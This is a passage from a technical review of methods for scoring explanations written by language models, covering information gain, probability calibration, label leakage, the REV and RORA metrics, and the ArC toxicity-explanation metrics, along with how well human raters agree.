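One remedy is to ask the model whether the claim is true and compare the probabilities of the tokens "true" and "false". Another is to have the model answer many times and group the answers that mean the same thing. *Optimizing Agentic Reasoning with Retrieval via Synthetic Semantic Information Gain Reward* (2026) does this with the help of an entailment classifier, a program trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. "Closed" and "not open" then count as one answer in the calculation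 of the model's uncertainty.

### From entailment labels to graded probabilities

Entailment classifiers can also score premises directly. Most learn from pairs of sentences that people have labeled "entailment", "contradiction" or "neutral", and the probability they give to "entailment" can serve as a measure of support. But this number estimates how likely an annotator is to choose that label, not how likely the claim is to be true. Given "today is Monday", a good classifier should be almost certain that "the museum is closed today" is neutral, although the premise raises the claim's probability from 1/8 to 1/2. Claims with probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9 can both be neutral. These classifiers therefore suit the strict zero-surprisal standard of sufficiency better than they suit information gain.

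Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Always Tell Me The Odds*, trained language models to give graded probabilities instead. They divided the range from 0 to 1 into equal bins, trying 10, 20 and 100, and gave each bin its own token. Given a context and a claim, the model assigns a probability to each bin. Its estimate is the average of the bins' values, weighted by those probabilities. Suppose there are ten bins, each valued at its midpoint, and the model puts 60 percent on the top bin, 30 percent on the next and 10 percent on the third. The estimate is then 0.95 × 0.6 + 0.85 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.90. The training target was a narrow bell curve around the correct value, spread over neighboring bins, so the model could learn to distinguish 0.81 from 0.89 even though both fall in the same bin.

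Human ratings of probability are scarce, so Wang and colleagues added two other kinds of training data. For the first, four language models reasoned about more pairs of sentences and estimated the probabilities. Where the estimates differed widely, another model rated the reasoning behind each, and estimates with better reasoning got more weight. The second kind consisted of pairs for which only the order of the probabilities is known, such as a more and a less plausible ending to a story. Training penalized the model if its probabilities for a pair were in the wrong order or too close together.

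The table compares the full version with three alternatives: a smaller model trained only on human ratings, two large models that output a number directly, and the true/false token method. The first three rows show rank correlations with reference probabilities, and the last shows the percentage of correct choices.

| Test | Smaller model | Stated numbers (two models) | True/false tokens | Full version |
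|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNLI (human ratings) | 0.71 | 0.63, 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.81 |
| EntailmentBank (rewritten entailment trees) | 0.50 | 0.78, 0.76 | 0.56 | 0.79 |
| GNLI (varied kinds of text) | 0.59 | 0.76, 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.82 |
| HellaSwag (choosing an ending) | 42 | 58, 75 | 75 | 96 |

The full version beat every alternative on 12 of the 14 tests. But on entailment trees, which are closest to the explanations discussed here, it was barely better than asking a large model for a number. The large improvement on HellaSwag came from training on ordered pairs, some of them taken from HellaSwag itself. Without that training, the score was 76.

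A high rank correlation also doesn't guarantee correct gains. If a model reported the square of every true probability, it would rank all claims perfectly but double every surprisal and every gain. Using ten bins valued at their midpoints also keeps every estimate between 0.05 and 0.95, so no premise can produce a gain of more than about 4.2 bits, and no explanation can reach the zero surprisal that Sanders and colleagues require.

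### Stated and token-level confidence

Probabilities that a model states in its output are easy to get, but Wang and colleagues note that they cluster on a few common values, such as 10 or 75 percent. This matters most for conditional gains, which are often small. If a model gives 95 percent both with and without a premise, the premise's measured gain is zero, even if the proper figures were 93 percent without it and 97 percent with it. Token probabilities are finer-grained but often poorly calibrated, meaning that claims given 80 percent aren't true 80 percent of the time.

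Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025), in *From Evidence to Belief*, tested whether language models' confidence responds to evidence as it should. They gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o questions with different kinds of evidence and measured stated confidence, token probability and agreement among repeated answers. On science questions, GPT-3.5's average stated confidence was 0.85 without evidence, 0.94 with correct evidence and 0.83 with conflicting evidence. Evidence taken from another question should have left it at 0.85 but lowered it to 0.71, a larger change than either correct or conflicting evidence produced.

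These figures are only a rough guide to information gain, because they measure the model's confidence in whatever answer it gave, and that answer could change with the evidence. They still suggest that a relevance test based on stated confidence could count a harmless aside as evidence against the claim. Oddly, the harm was smaller when the irrelevant text came from a different subject, such as arithmetic problems beside science questions, so an aside on a neighboring topic may lose more points than one on a remote topic.

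The three measures also gave different results for the strength of evidence. Stated confidence and agreement among repeated answers were higher for stronger evidence, such as a recent finding or one from a reputable source, but token probability was not.

### Do models update coherently?

Information gain combines at least two probabilities, so they need to be consistent with each other. Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* with short texts in which, for example, a speaker names a favorite author. They measured the probabilities of "Jane Austen" and "William Shakespeare" before and after the speaker mentions a preference for "social observers" and, separately, the probability of that remark after each name. By Bayes' theorem, the remark should multiply the odds of Austen over Shakespeare by the ratio of its probability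 after "Jane Austen" to its probability after "William Shakespeare".

Over 6,460 such comparisons, the correlation between the expected and actual changes in the logarithm of the odds ranged from 0.48 for a small GPT-2 model to 0.74 for a Qwen model with about 15 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). Larger models were generally more consistent. But all the models changed their log odds too little, on average by less than half the expected amount. If that held for the traveler, "today is Monday" would raise her probability from 0.125 to only about 0.27 instead of 0.5, a gain of 1.1 bits instead of 2. Even the best models moved in the right direction only about three-quarters of the time, a serious error rate for a relevance test that depends on the sign of the change.

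Imran and colleagues measured the probability of wordings, and warn that this may not represent what a model believes. They also tested only small models that had not been trained as assistants. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) tested newer models that can reason before answering. They asked the models for the probabilities of related events and checked whether a bettor could exploit the answers. For example, someone who gives 0.6 to "the museum is open" and 0.5 to "the museum is closed" should be willing to pay 1.10 for two bets that together return exactly 1.

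When each question came in a separate chat, more than half of the sets of answers were exploitable for almost every model and rule tested. When the questions came in one chat, the share fell to 10 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one set in 30 for Gemma 4. A scoring program that asks for P(C) and P(C | R) in separate calls therefore uses the method that gave less coherent answers. Asking for both in one chat helps, though the model may also adjust its second answer to fit the first.

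Filbry and colleagues also found that models updated badly when they had to answer at once, but reasoning models calculated the new probabilities almost exactly when the task supplied the starting probabilities and the likelihoods. For cases too complex for an exact formula, Gemini needed to write and run code. The arithmetic of updating is therefore no longer the main obstacle. An ordinary explanation doesn't supply the likelihoods, and a model can be perfectly coherent while starting from the wrong ones. Long exchanges may also make updating worse. In games with hidden information, *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) found that models' internal estimates followed Bayes' theorem better than their stated ones in early rounds, but that updating deteriorated as play continued.

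### Rating the criteria directly

A language-model judge can avoid probabilities by rating acceptability, relevance and sufficiency directly, as GPT-4 did for the television trees. The score then depends on how the judge interprets words such as "relevant". *ExecRubrics* (Dhole, Clarke and Agichtein, 2026) tested judges on ArgQuality, a collection of arguments that people had rated. A Qwen model that applied written criteria such as cogency preferred the better argument of a pair 76 percent of the time. GPT-5.5, given no criteria, did so 90 percent of the time. The methods also differed in that GPT-5.5 read all the pairs in one file, but the written criteria didn't make up for a weaker judge.

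Dhole and colleagues then had language models translate the criteria into ordinary computer programs, which need no judge. The best program reached 91 percent. It could use tools that measure readability and count keywords, so its success suggests that surface features predict much of what people preferred in this collection. Such programs are fast and give the same score every time, but Dhole and colleagues warn that a model could learn to satisfy their checks without arguing any better.

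### Usable information

The methods above use a model as a general source of probabilities. Usable information instead measures how much an explanation helps a particular kind of model to predict the answer. Ordinary information theory assumes an ideal reader with unlimited computing power, for whom an answer in an unbreakable code is as informative as the same answer in plain English. Usable information limits the reader to a family of models, V:

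usable information from R about Y = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | R)

Here Y is the answer and R is the explanation. H_V(Y) is the lowest average surprisal that any model in the family can achieve without the explanation, and H_V(Y | R) is the lowest that any can achieve with it. In practice, researchers train one model without explanations and another with them. For a single example, the difference in surprisal is the second model's log probability for the answer minus the first's. This has the same form as information gain, with trained models in place of a person.

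The definition partly settles whose probabilities to use, because the chosen family acts as the reader. It also credits steps that an ideal reader wouldn't need, such as the intermediate conclusions of a proof, if they make the answer easier for a real model to predict.

Zhu and Rudzicz (2023) used this measure in *Measuring Information in Text Explanations* to score *informativeness*, the usable information that an explanation carries about the answer. Their second score, *relevance*, is the information that the explanation shares with the question's input. They estimated it by training a model to match each explanation with its own input among several others. In informal logic, relevance instead concerns the claim.

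The researchers applied the scores to explanations of whether one sentence follows from another. Relevance mostly tracked shared words and similar meaning, which accounted for nearly 60 percent of its variation under two of the three methods for turning text into numbers. Under the third, the estimated relevance of ChatGPT's explanations was zero. Informativeness was harder to interpret. A language model's ratings of reasoning accounted for at most about a fifth of its variation, and it rose with rated coherence under one method but fell under another.

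The informativeness values were also tiny, at −0.002 and 0.032 for two of the methods. With natural logarithms, the maximum for three equally common answers is about 1.10. ChatGPT had seen the correct answer before it wrote each explanation, so the answer should often have been easy to infer. The values were therefore probably low because the models failed to extract the information, not because the explanations lacked it. Zhu and Rudzicz had no human ratings to check this against.

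Length may matter as well. *Rationales Are Not Silver Bullets* (2025) compared seven datasets and found a correlation of 0.895 between the average length of their explanations and the usable information in them. But five of the seven information values lie between −0.002 and 0.005, so the correlation depends mostly on the other two. A correlation across datasets also doesn't show that a longer explanation for the same question would score higher.

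### Explanations that repeat the answer

Suppose the traveler asks why the museum is closed and is told, "The museum's doors are shut to visitors today." If she takes this as given, the claim is practically certain, and the gain is 3 bits, slightly more than the 2.94 bits she gets from learning the day and the museum's rule. The circular explanation therefore passes the tests of relevance and sufficiency and scores higher than the real one, although it gives no reason for the closure. Govier's account of acceptability would exclude it, because the reasons for believing a premise must not depend on already accepting the claim, but the formula for gain doesn't include that condition.

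Researchers call the broader problem label leakage, where "label" means the correct answer in a dataset. An explanation leaks the label if its wording gives the answer away, whether by a paraphrase or by a sentence such as "The answer is True." Many good explanations end by stating the answer, but an explanation may score well just for doing so, whatever the quality of its reasons.

Kim and colleagues' experiment shows how readily models use leaked answers. For some science questions, the supporting text gave the right answer but based it on guesswork or vague memory. GPT-3.5's accuracy rose from 67 percent without any text to 85 percent with this flawed text, about the same as the 84 percent it achieved with proper evidence.

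### REV: subtracting a baseline

Chen, Brahman and colleagues (2022), in *REV*, tried to solve the problem by giving the model the answer in advance. They combined each question and answer into a plain statement, the baseline B. For "Where can personal mushrooms be kept fresh?" and "refrigerator", the baseline is "Personal mushrooms can be kept fresh in the refrigerator." An explanation should then get credit only for what it adds:

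usable information from R about Y, given B = H_V(Y | B) − H_V(Y | R and B)

Each term on the right is an average surprisal. Chen and colleagues trained one model, g′, to predict the answer from the baseline alone and another, g, to predict it from the explanation and the baseline. Replacing the averages with the surprisals for one example gives

REV = −log g′(y | b) − [−log g(y | r, b)] = log g(y | r, b) − log g′(y | b)

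The score is positive if the explanation made the answer more probable than the baseline did, and negative if it made the answer less probable.

The table below shows how this might work for the museum example, with invented probabilities for the answer "closed". In the second column, the model can easily find the answer in the baseline, "The museum is closed today." In the third, it can less easily identify which part of the baseline is the answer.

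| Text given to the model | Baseline clear | Baseline less clear |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline alone | 0.95 | 0.60 |
| Baseline and "The museum's doors are shut to visitors today" | 0.95 (REV 0 bits) | 0.90 (REV 0.58 bits) |
| Baseline, the day and the museum's rule | 0.98 (REV 0.04 bits) | 0.75 (REV 0.32 bits) |

If the baseline makes the answer clear, the circular explanation correctly scores zero, but the real one scores close to zero too, because little surprisal is left to remove. If the baseline makes the answer less clear, repeating the answer can help the model predict it more than giving a reason does. REV needs a baseline that gives no credit for repetition but leaves the answer uncertain enough for a reason to raise the score.

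This worked fairly well in Chen and colleagues' tests on everyday questions from the ECQA collection. REV gave low scores to baseline statements used as explanations, whereas two older metrics, which measure how much an explanation improves a model's accuracy, gave them high scores. Human raters judged explanations from four sources for 230 questions, first deciding whether each explanation justified the answer and then how much information it added. REV ranked the four sources in the same order as the raters did, while the older metrics reversed two of them. However, the raters didn't score the baseline statements, because they had been trained to recognize these as empty, so the human check didn't directly test circular explanations.

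An explanation can also get a high REV score when it supports a wrong answer. GPT-3 answered 77 percent of one set of questions correctly and LaMDA, a Google model, 59 percent, but their explanations had nearly equal average scores, 0.92 and 0.99. For both models, explanations of right and wrong answers scored about the same. Chen and colleagues describe REV as a complement to accuracy and acknowledge that it doesn't check whether explanations are factual.

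### RORA: making the giveaway words useless

Jiang, Lu and colleagues (2024) found in *RORA* that REV's baseline fails on true-or-false questions. They tested it on StrategyQA, where each question takes several facts to answer (for example, whether Chuck Norris could ride a horse). REV gave the human-written lists of relevant facts an average score of −0.038, but gave 0.147 to explanations that only stated the answer.

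Just restating the question scored even higher on REV, at 0.436, probably because REV doesn't give its models the question separately. A model can compare "Where can personal mushrooms be kept fresh?" with the baseline statement and identify "refrigerator" as the answer because it is the part missing from the question. A person reading an explanation already knows the question and would learn nothing from seeing it again.

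RORA starts from the question instead of the baseline statement and tries to prevent the model from using leaked answers. It has four steps:

1. A small, simple model learns to guess the answer from the explanation alone. Because it is too simple to follow the reasoning, it relies on giveaway words. The program measures how much each word contributes to the guesses across the whole dataset and marks the words above a threshold.
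2. A second model rewrites the marked words to suit each possible answer. The rewritten explanations keep their original correct answer.
3. A third model learns to predict the answer from the question and all versions of the explanation. A penalty in training discourages it from relying on anything that works in one version but not in another.
4. The score is the logarithm of this model's probability for the correct answer, minus that of a model that saw only the question.

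For the circular museum explanation, the first step should mark "shut". The second step produces "The museum's doors are open to visitors today" and keeps "closed" as the correct answer. The third step gives the model "closed" with both "shut" and "open", so neither word helps. If the defense works perfectly, the probability of "closed" returns to 1/8 and the score is 0. "Today is Monday" contains no giveaway word, so it keeps its value.

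Blanking out the marked words would be less effective, because the gaps can also reveal the answer. In English, "not" follows an auxiliary verb, so a gap after "could" suggests a negative. Jiang and colleagues found in early trials that models learned to use such clues.

The next table gives the average scores on StrategyQA. The last column shows usable information, measured with the question as the baseline and no defense against leakage.

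| Explanation | REV | RORA | No defense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant facts | −0.038 | 0.115 | 0.121 |
| Relevant facts, then the answer | 0.145 | 0.119 | 0.673 |
| Question and answer as a statement | −0.005 | 0.043 | 0.505 |
| The answer alone | 0.147 | 0.038 | 0.673 |

With two equally likely answers and natural logarithms, the highest possible average score is 0.693. Without a defense, an explanation that only states the answer therefore scores close to this maximum, and adding the facts makes no difference. RORA ranks the facts above both empty explanations and scores them almost the same whether or not the answer follows them.

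Jiang and colleagues also had people rate explanations by four language models for 229 questions, asking whether each explanation supported the answer and how much it added to the question and answer. RORA ranked the four models in the same order as the raters did. For individual explanations, its correlation with the ratings was 0.36, compared with 0.05 for REV. This is a clear improvement, but it accounts for only about 13 percent of the variation in the ratings. The instructions also told raters to ignore factual errors, so the ratings don't show whether RORA gives higher scores to explanations that deserve belief.

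RORA doesn't remove all leakage. On ECQA, statements that only combined the question and answer scored 0.325, not far below the 0.398 for human-written explanations from another collection, CoS-E. RORA's first step can also mark only those words that give away answers regularly enough for a simple model to learn them. It might miss "The guards are turning every visitor away," which is nearly as circular as the original.

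The program can also make the opposite error, because real reasons often share words with the answer. It might mark "closes" in "The museum closes on Mondays" and change it to "opens", destroying a good premise. Jiang and colleagues report that the second model usually restores words marked by mistake, except those strongly associated with the answer, which would include "closes". If the penalty is set very high, the model stops learning from the explanations, and every score falls toward zero.

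### Information gain at each step

Researchers also use information gain to score individual steps of a model's reasoning, often to reward useful steps during training. *Think or Not?* (2025) asks the model for its final answer after each step and records the probability of every option. One of its scores is the drop in the model's overall uncertainty about the answer, and another is the change in the model's confidence in the correct option.

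The first of these can reward mistakes. *The Stepwise Informativeness Assumption* (2026) gives the example of a model that starts at even odds between a right and a wrong answer. Its next step is equally likely to raise the probability of the right answer to 0.9 or lower it to 0.1. Either way, the model's uncertainty falls from 1 bit to 0.47, so the step looks informative. But the average change in the right answer's log-probability is ½ log₂(0.9/0.5) + ½ log₂(0.1/0.5), or about −0.74 bits.

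Measuring the gain for the correct answer avoids this mistake but is more exposed to leakage. Suppose an explanation tells the traveler that today is Monday, that the museum closes on Mondays, and that it is therefore closed. The three steps gain 2.00, 0.94 and 0.06 bits. If the explanation instead begins with "The museum is closed today", that sentence gets all 3 bits and the two reasons get none.

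Several recent methods do not fix this weakness. *PRInTS* (2025) has a model finish a task many times from the point before a step and many times from the point after it, then scores the step by the change in average accuracy. A step that states the right answer would score very well. *IG-Search* (2026) scores a web search by comparing the probability of the correct answer given the documents found with its probability given random documents. This prevents a search from earning credit just for adding text, but a search that finds a document stating the answer still gets full credit. That is reasonable for a search, whose purpose is to find the answer, but not for an explanation. *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* (2026) penalizes reasoning that keeps returning to the same earlier information, which discourages repeating the answer but not stating it the first time.

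*Dr. Free* (2026) comes closer to a defense. It trains a model to write questions that need several documents, and compares the probability of the answer given the full evidence with its probability given "shortcut contexts", which make the answer easier to reach. If a shortcut makes the answer just as probable, the model gets no reward for the rest of the evidence. The method also rejects questions if only the passage the model started from supports the answer. These checks catch questions that are too easy, but they don't test whether a sentence gives a reason for the answer or repeats it.

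A scorer could also find the point where the reasoning first states the answer and count only the gains before it. *Reasoning that Travels* (2026) locates this point for a different purpose, by searching the reasoning for the numerical answer in mathematics problems and using a language-model judge for other questions. The judge's instructions forbid it to infer an unstated answer, so a hint that makes the answer almost obvious would not count as stating it.

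This check matters most when the model knew the answer before it wrote the explanation, as in Zhu and Rudzicz's study and one of Chen and colleagues' tests. *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models shown the answer tend to state it early and write toward it instead of working it out. Models trained on such text also tended to state answers early. On new mathematics problems, without being shown the answers, two of these models gave the correct answer within the first fifth of their reasoning in 49 and 45 percent of cases, compared with about 36 percent for models trained on reasoning written without the answer. The two models also wrote more and scored worse.

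## Scoring reasons by the model's own confidence in them

The information scores measure how much an explanation helps a model reach an answer. Argument-based Consistency, or ArC, instead measures how confidently a model generates its reasons and whether it keeps to them when prompted again. Mothilal, Roy and colleagues (2025) developed it in *Human-Aligned Faithfulness in Toxicity Explanations of LLMs* for explanations of why a text is or is not toxic, meaning insulting, hateful or otherwise harmful. They compare these explanations with how a rational person with full knowledge of the text would argue. The word "faithfulness" in the original name was misleading because it usually means that an explanation reports what actually led the model to its answer. Mothilal, Roy and colleagues (2026) dropped it from the published version, *Argument-Based Consistency in Toxicity Explanations of LLMs*.

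ArC's six metrics come from relevance and sufficiency. None measures acceptability, because Mothilal and colleagues assume that a rational person's argument would be acceptable to some audience. A reason that misdescribes the text can therefore still score well.

### Three rounds of questions

Suppose a model reads the comment "Nobody in that office has a working brain, and someone should slap the manager." ArC prompts the model in three stages.

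1. **Justify the verdict.** The prompt asks whether the text is toxic and requests reasons that are "non-redundant and jointly sufficient". The model might answer that the comment is toxic because it insults the staff and because it encourages violence.
2. **Uphold the set of reasons.** The next prompts show the text with all the reasons and ask whether any additional reason is required. One prompt asks for reasons based solely on the text, and another asks for reasons based on outside information.
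3. **Uphold each reason.** If the verdict was "toxic", the prompt shows one reason at a time and asks whether any more are required. If it was "non-toxic", the prompt shows all the reasons except one and asks the same question.

Every prompt starts a new conversation. In the second stage, the ideal model needs nothing more. In the third stage, it treats each reason for "toxic" as sufficient by itself and detects the absence of any reason for "non-toxic".

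### From token probabilities to six metrics

Most of the metrics depend on the model's confidence in a reason, which ArC calculates from the probabilities of its tokens:

U = w₁ × (−log p₁) + w₂ × (−log p₂) + … + wₙ × (−log pₙ)

confidence = e^(−U)

Here p₁ is the probability the model gave the first token, and w₁ is that token's weight. To set the weights, a program deletes each token in turn, and a separate model estimates how much the meaning changes. The weights add up to 1, so a reason's confidence score doesn't drop just because the reason is long.

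Suppose a reason has one important word with a probability of 0.4 and four minor words with probabilities of 0.9. If the important word gets half the weight, the confidence is 0.4^0.5 × 0.9^0.5, or 0.60. With equal weights it would be about 0.77.

Duan, Cheng and colleagues (2023) introduced the weighting in *Shifting Attention to Relevance* to detect wrong answers to factual questions. They measured how often a wrong answer gets a higher uncertainty score than a right one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Over four models and two sets of questions, the weighted score averaged 0.678. The plain sum of token surprisals did almost as well, at 0.675, and the sum divided by length reached 0.644. A version that compares several sampled answers reached 0.727, but ArC uses a single answer. This kind of confidence is therefore a modest guide even to wrong answers, and Duan and colleagues did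 not design it to detect weak reasons.

The main relevance metric, Strength of Support, adds a measure of how similar each reason is to the text:

Strength of Support = average over the reasons of (0.8 × confidence in the reason + 0.2 × its similarity to the text)

The formula doesn't compare the reason with the verdict. "The comment mentions a manager" resembles the text and is easy to word, so it could score well without giving any reason to call the comment toxic.

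The other five metrics are as follows.

- **Diversity in Support** multiplies the difference in meaning between two reasons by the confidence in them, and averages the result over all pairs.
- **Unused Internal Information** applies to any extra reasons the model gives when asked to look again at the text. It averages the model's confidence in them and their difference from the original reasons. Lower is better.
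- **Unused External Information** does the same for extra reasons based on outside information.
- **Reason Sufficiency** applies to "toxic" verdicts. It multiplies the confidence in the model's decision about a single reason by 1 if the decision is "sufficient", 0.5 if it is doubtful and 0.1 if it is "insufficient". Confident and novel extra reasons lower the result.
- **Reason Necessity** applies to "non-toxic" verdicts. It is high if the model confidently decides that something is missing and then supplies a reason like the one left out.

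### What the models did

Mothilal and colleagues tested three Llama models, with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters, and Ministral-8B. All four date from 2024 and are much weaker than current models. They used 1,024 texts from each of five datasets. CivilComments and HateXplain contain people's online comments and posts, ToxiGen contains text written by a language model, and RealToxicityPrompts and ImplicitToxicity contain both. This table averages the results over the datasets.

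| Metric | Llama-3B | Llama-8B | Llama-70B | Ministral-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strength of Support | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.70 | 0.55 |
| Diversity in Support | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.29 |
| Unused Internal Information (lower is better) | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.63 | 0.50 |
| Unused External Information (lower is better) | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.64 | 0.51 |
| Reason Sufficiency | 0.04 | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| Reason Necessity | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.05 | 0.30 |

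Strength of Support ranged from 0.54 to 0.72 across individual datasets, and Llama-70B had the highest value on each. It also had the highest Diversity in Support, but that metric includes confidence, so part of its lead may come from more confident wording rather than more varied reasons.

Llama-70B has the worst scores for unused information because the averages leave out every text for which a model gave no extra reasons. It rated its reasons as sufficient for 89 to 98 percent of the texts, depending on the dataset and the prompt, and usually added nothing. Its score for internal information is therefore an average over only 265 texts, about 5 percent of the total, including 12 from RealToxicityPrompts. If we count the omitted texts as zero, Llama-70B goes from worst to best on this score, as its average falls from 0.63 to about 0.03 while the other models' averages lie between 0.39 and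 0.50.

Llama-8B rated its reasons as sufficient for about half the texts, yet gave extra reasons for more than 80 percent of them. Mothilal and colleagues treat this as inconsistent, but the prompt may be partly responsible. Its question about whether any additional reason is required is followed by the instruction to "provide any additional reason(s) you have identified", so a model that answers "none required" and then lists two more reasons has followed the instructions.

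Reason Sufficiency scores are also low partly because the formula caps any decision of "insufficient" at 0.1. Llama-8B scored highest because it called a single reason sufficient in 73 to 81 percent of cases, compared with 8 to 30 percent for Llama-70B. More than half of the decisions from Llama-3B and Ministral-8B were irrelevant to the question, such as repeating that the text was toxic. Their scores therefore mostly reflect a failure to follow the prompt rather than how they judge sufficiency.

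Ministral-8B's lead in Reason Necessity has a similar explanation. It tended to generate requests for more reasons whatever the verdict, which lowers its score on toxic texts and raises it on non-toxic ones. The researchers had also mostly selected toxic texts, so there were few non-toxic verdicts to score. Ministral-8B's HateXplain score of 0.24 comes from two texts.

### Must every reason for "toxic" be enough?

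Mothilal and colleagues argue that a careful person needs little evidence to call a text toxic and much more to clear it. If a forum bans threats and slurs, a moderator who finds a threat in a comment can remove the comment without looking for a slur, but she has to rule out both before clearing it. A reason for removing a comment should therefore be sufficient alone, while each reason for keeping it should be necessary.

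This works when each reason identifies a complete violation. But some texts are toxic only because several small faults add up. A comment might combine sarcastic praise, a condescending nickname and a remark about the reader's age, none of which alone would justify removing it. Such cases are likely in these datasets because, where a dataset gave a probability that a text was toxic, the researchers deliberately included texts with probabilities between 0.5 and 0.6.

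Other reasons are good but sufficient only together. Suppose a model explains that a post ends with the number 88, and that neo-Nazis use 88 as code for a Nazi salute. The number alone could be a year of birth, and the fact about neo-Nazis doesn't show that this post contains the code.

Whether a reason is necessary or sufficient also depends on how the offense is defined. *HateXScore* (2026), a rival set of metrics for explanations of hate speech, checks whether an explanation identifies a protected group under a chosen policy. If the policy counts abuse as hate speech only when it targets such a group, an explanation must establish both the abuse and the target. Each reason is then necessary for a verdict of "hate speech", and a single reason, such as the absence of a protected group, is enough to reject that verdict. ArC assumes the opposite for toxicity.

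Requiring every reason for "non-toxic" to be necessary has its own difficulties. "This is a recipe for lentil soup" may be enough to show that a text is non-toxic, which makes "it contains no threats" unnecessary. If an explanation had to rule out every kind of harm separately, few explanations would be complete, because one could always add another. Yet the ideal model is supposed to classify its reasons as complete in the second stage.

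ArC's ideal also conflicts with the conditional definition of relevance, which requires a premise to add support when the others are already given. If each reason for "toxic" is sufficient by itself, it adds nothing once another is given, like Dana's two reasons for being unable to vote. ArC's ideal explanation of a toxic verdict would therefore fail Sanders and colleagues' relevance test whenever it had more than one reason, while its ideal explanation of a non-toxic verdict could pass, because every reason would be needed.

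ArC measures redundancy as similarity of meaning, which avoids a contradiction in its formulas. "It insults the staff" and "it encourages violence" mean different things, even if either would be enough to show that a text is toxic. Mothilal and colleagues acknowledge that reasons for toxicity can be "independently important but collectively redundant". But the first prompt specifies reasons that are non-redundant and jointly sufficient, and a model could reasonably follow this by giving only the reasons it needs. If it then correctly rates each one as insufficient alone, its Reason Sufficiency will be low.

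Llama-70B's answers may reflect such an understanding. It usually rated its full list of reasons sufficient and a single reason insufficient. When one reason was missing for a non-toxic text, it requested another in only 1 to 9 percent of cases. ArC counts both third-stage results as failures, but they fit a simple view in which support accumulates, so one reason is usually too little and all but one are usually enough.

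### Does confident wording show good support?

An example from Mothilal and colleagues suggests that a model's confidence in a reason doesn't show how well the reason supports its verdict. A commenter calls an executive a bastard who should be "drawn and quartered", and complains that the commenter's spouse will lose a pension. Llama-8B classified the comment as toxic and gave four reasons. When it was given only the reason about the profanity and violent language, its response was that more reasons were needed, and the reason scored 0.04 for sufficiency. When it was given only the weaker reason, about the lost pension and the anger it caused, its response was that no more were needed, and the reason scored 0.80, twenty times as high.

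Mothilal and colleagues reasonably present this as evidence that the model is inconsistent. It also means that a high Reason Sufficiency score doesn't show that a reason is sufficient. The score measures whether the model called the reason sufficient and how confidently it worded that decision, so any mistake in the model's judgement carries over to the score. *ARGUS* (Xiao and Li, 2026) approaches consistency differently. It represents a model's explanation as a graph of arguments that can attack one another, and uses formal rules to determine which arguments survive. If new evidence defeats an argument that should stand, the method finds the least change needed to restore it.

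Strength of Support has a more basic problem, because token probabilities measure how predictable a reason's wording is, not how well the reason supports the verdict. A stock phrase such as "the text uses offensive language" is predictable whether or not it is true of the text. An unusual but accurate observation about a coded insult may get a low score because few writers would phrase it that way. Giving more weight to the meaningful words doesn't solve this, since "offensive" is both meaningful and predictable.

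The comparison between Llama-3B and Llama-8B also gives reason to doubt that a model with more confident wording handles its reasons better. Llama-3B had the higher Strength of Support, which Mothilal and colleagues suggest shows the potential of distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one. But when they prompted Llama-3B to decide whether a single reason was enough, 60 to 75 percent of its decisions were irrelevant, compared with at most 1 percent for Llama-8B.

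Human ratings of related explanations provide less direct evidence for the same conclusion. In *Explain the Flag* (2026), annotators rated the content and fluency of explanations of why texts were hate speech. Explanations of incorrect verdicts got lower ratings for content but could still be acceptably fluent. A metric based mainly on the probability a model assigns to its own sentences is likely to have trouble with such explanations, although fluency is not the same as token probability.

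Mothilal and colleagues ran sanity checks on one model and one dataset by altering the reasons and seeing whether the scores moved as expected.

| Metric | Change to the reasons | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|
| Strength of Support | Replaced some with reasons for another text and halved their confidence | Fell 17% |
| Diversity in Support | Same change | Fell 22% |
| Unused Internal Information | Removed 25% of the extra reasons, choosing confident and novel ones | Fell 4% |
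| Unused External Information | Same change | Fell 3% |
| Reason Sufficiency | Removed 25% of the extra reasons at random | Rose 7% |
| Reason Necessity | Replaced 25% of the new reasons with reasons for another text | Fell 19% |

All the scores moved in the right direction, but much of this movement results from how they are calculated. Confidence makes up 80 percent of the weight in Strength of Support, so halving it by hand lowers the score even if the metric cannot recognize a misplaced reason. A better test would have recalculated the model's confidence in each replacement given its new text. Removing the extra reasons that contribute most to the unused-information scores also automatically lowers those scores. The check on Reason Sufficiency covered only cases where the model had classified the reason as sufficient. Where it had classified the reason as insufficient, the changes made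 no significant difference, because the penalty for that decision dominates the score.

Mothilal and colleagues did not test how well their metrics work because, they say, there are no benchmark datasets or earlier methods for comparison. They also doubt that human annotations can serve as a gold standard, since people understand toxicity differently. But raters who disagree about whether the comment on the executive is toxic could still judge whether its violent language is a better reason than the lost pension.

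## Agreement with human judgement

An automatic score is useful only if it is close to the rating a careful person would give. Researchers test this by comparing scores with human ratings, but people often disagree about arguments, and a single score cannot match two conflicting ratings. It therefore helps to know how well the raters agree with each other before comparing their ratings with the automatic scores.

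### How well people agree

Weir and colleagues named their collection of rated decompositions RDTE, for Recognizing Decompositional Textual Entailment. Two people rated each of about 1,000 decompositions, and their ratings matched 79 percent of the time.

Some of those matches would have happened by luck. Only 27 percent of the decompositions passed for sufficiency, and two raters who each passed 27 percent at random would agree 0.27² + 0.73² ≈ 61 percent of the time. Krippendorff's alpha, a standard measure of agreement, corrects for this:

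alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

Alpha is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. In this simple example, it is 1 − 0.21/0.39, or about 0.46. Weir and colleagues report an alpha of 0.53 for RDTE, which they calculated before the raters settled their disagreements. This is below the 0.67 that researchers often want before they rely on a set of ratings.

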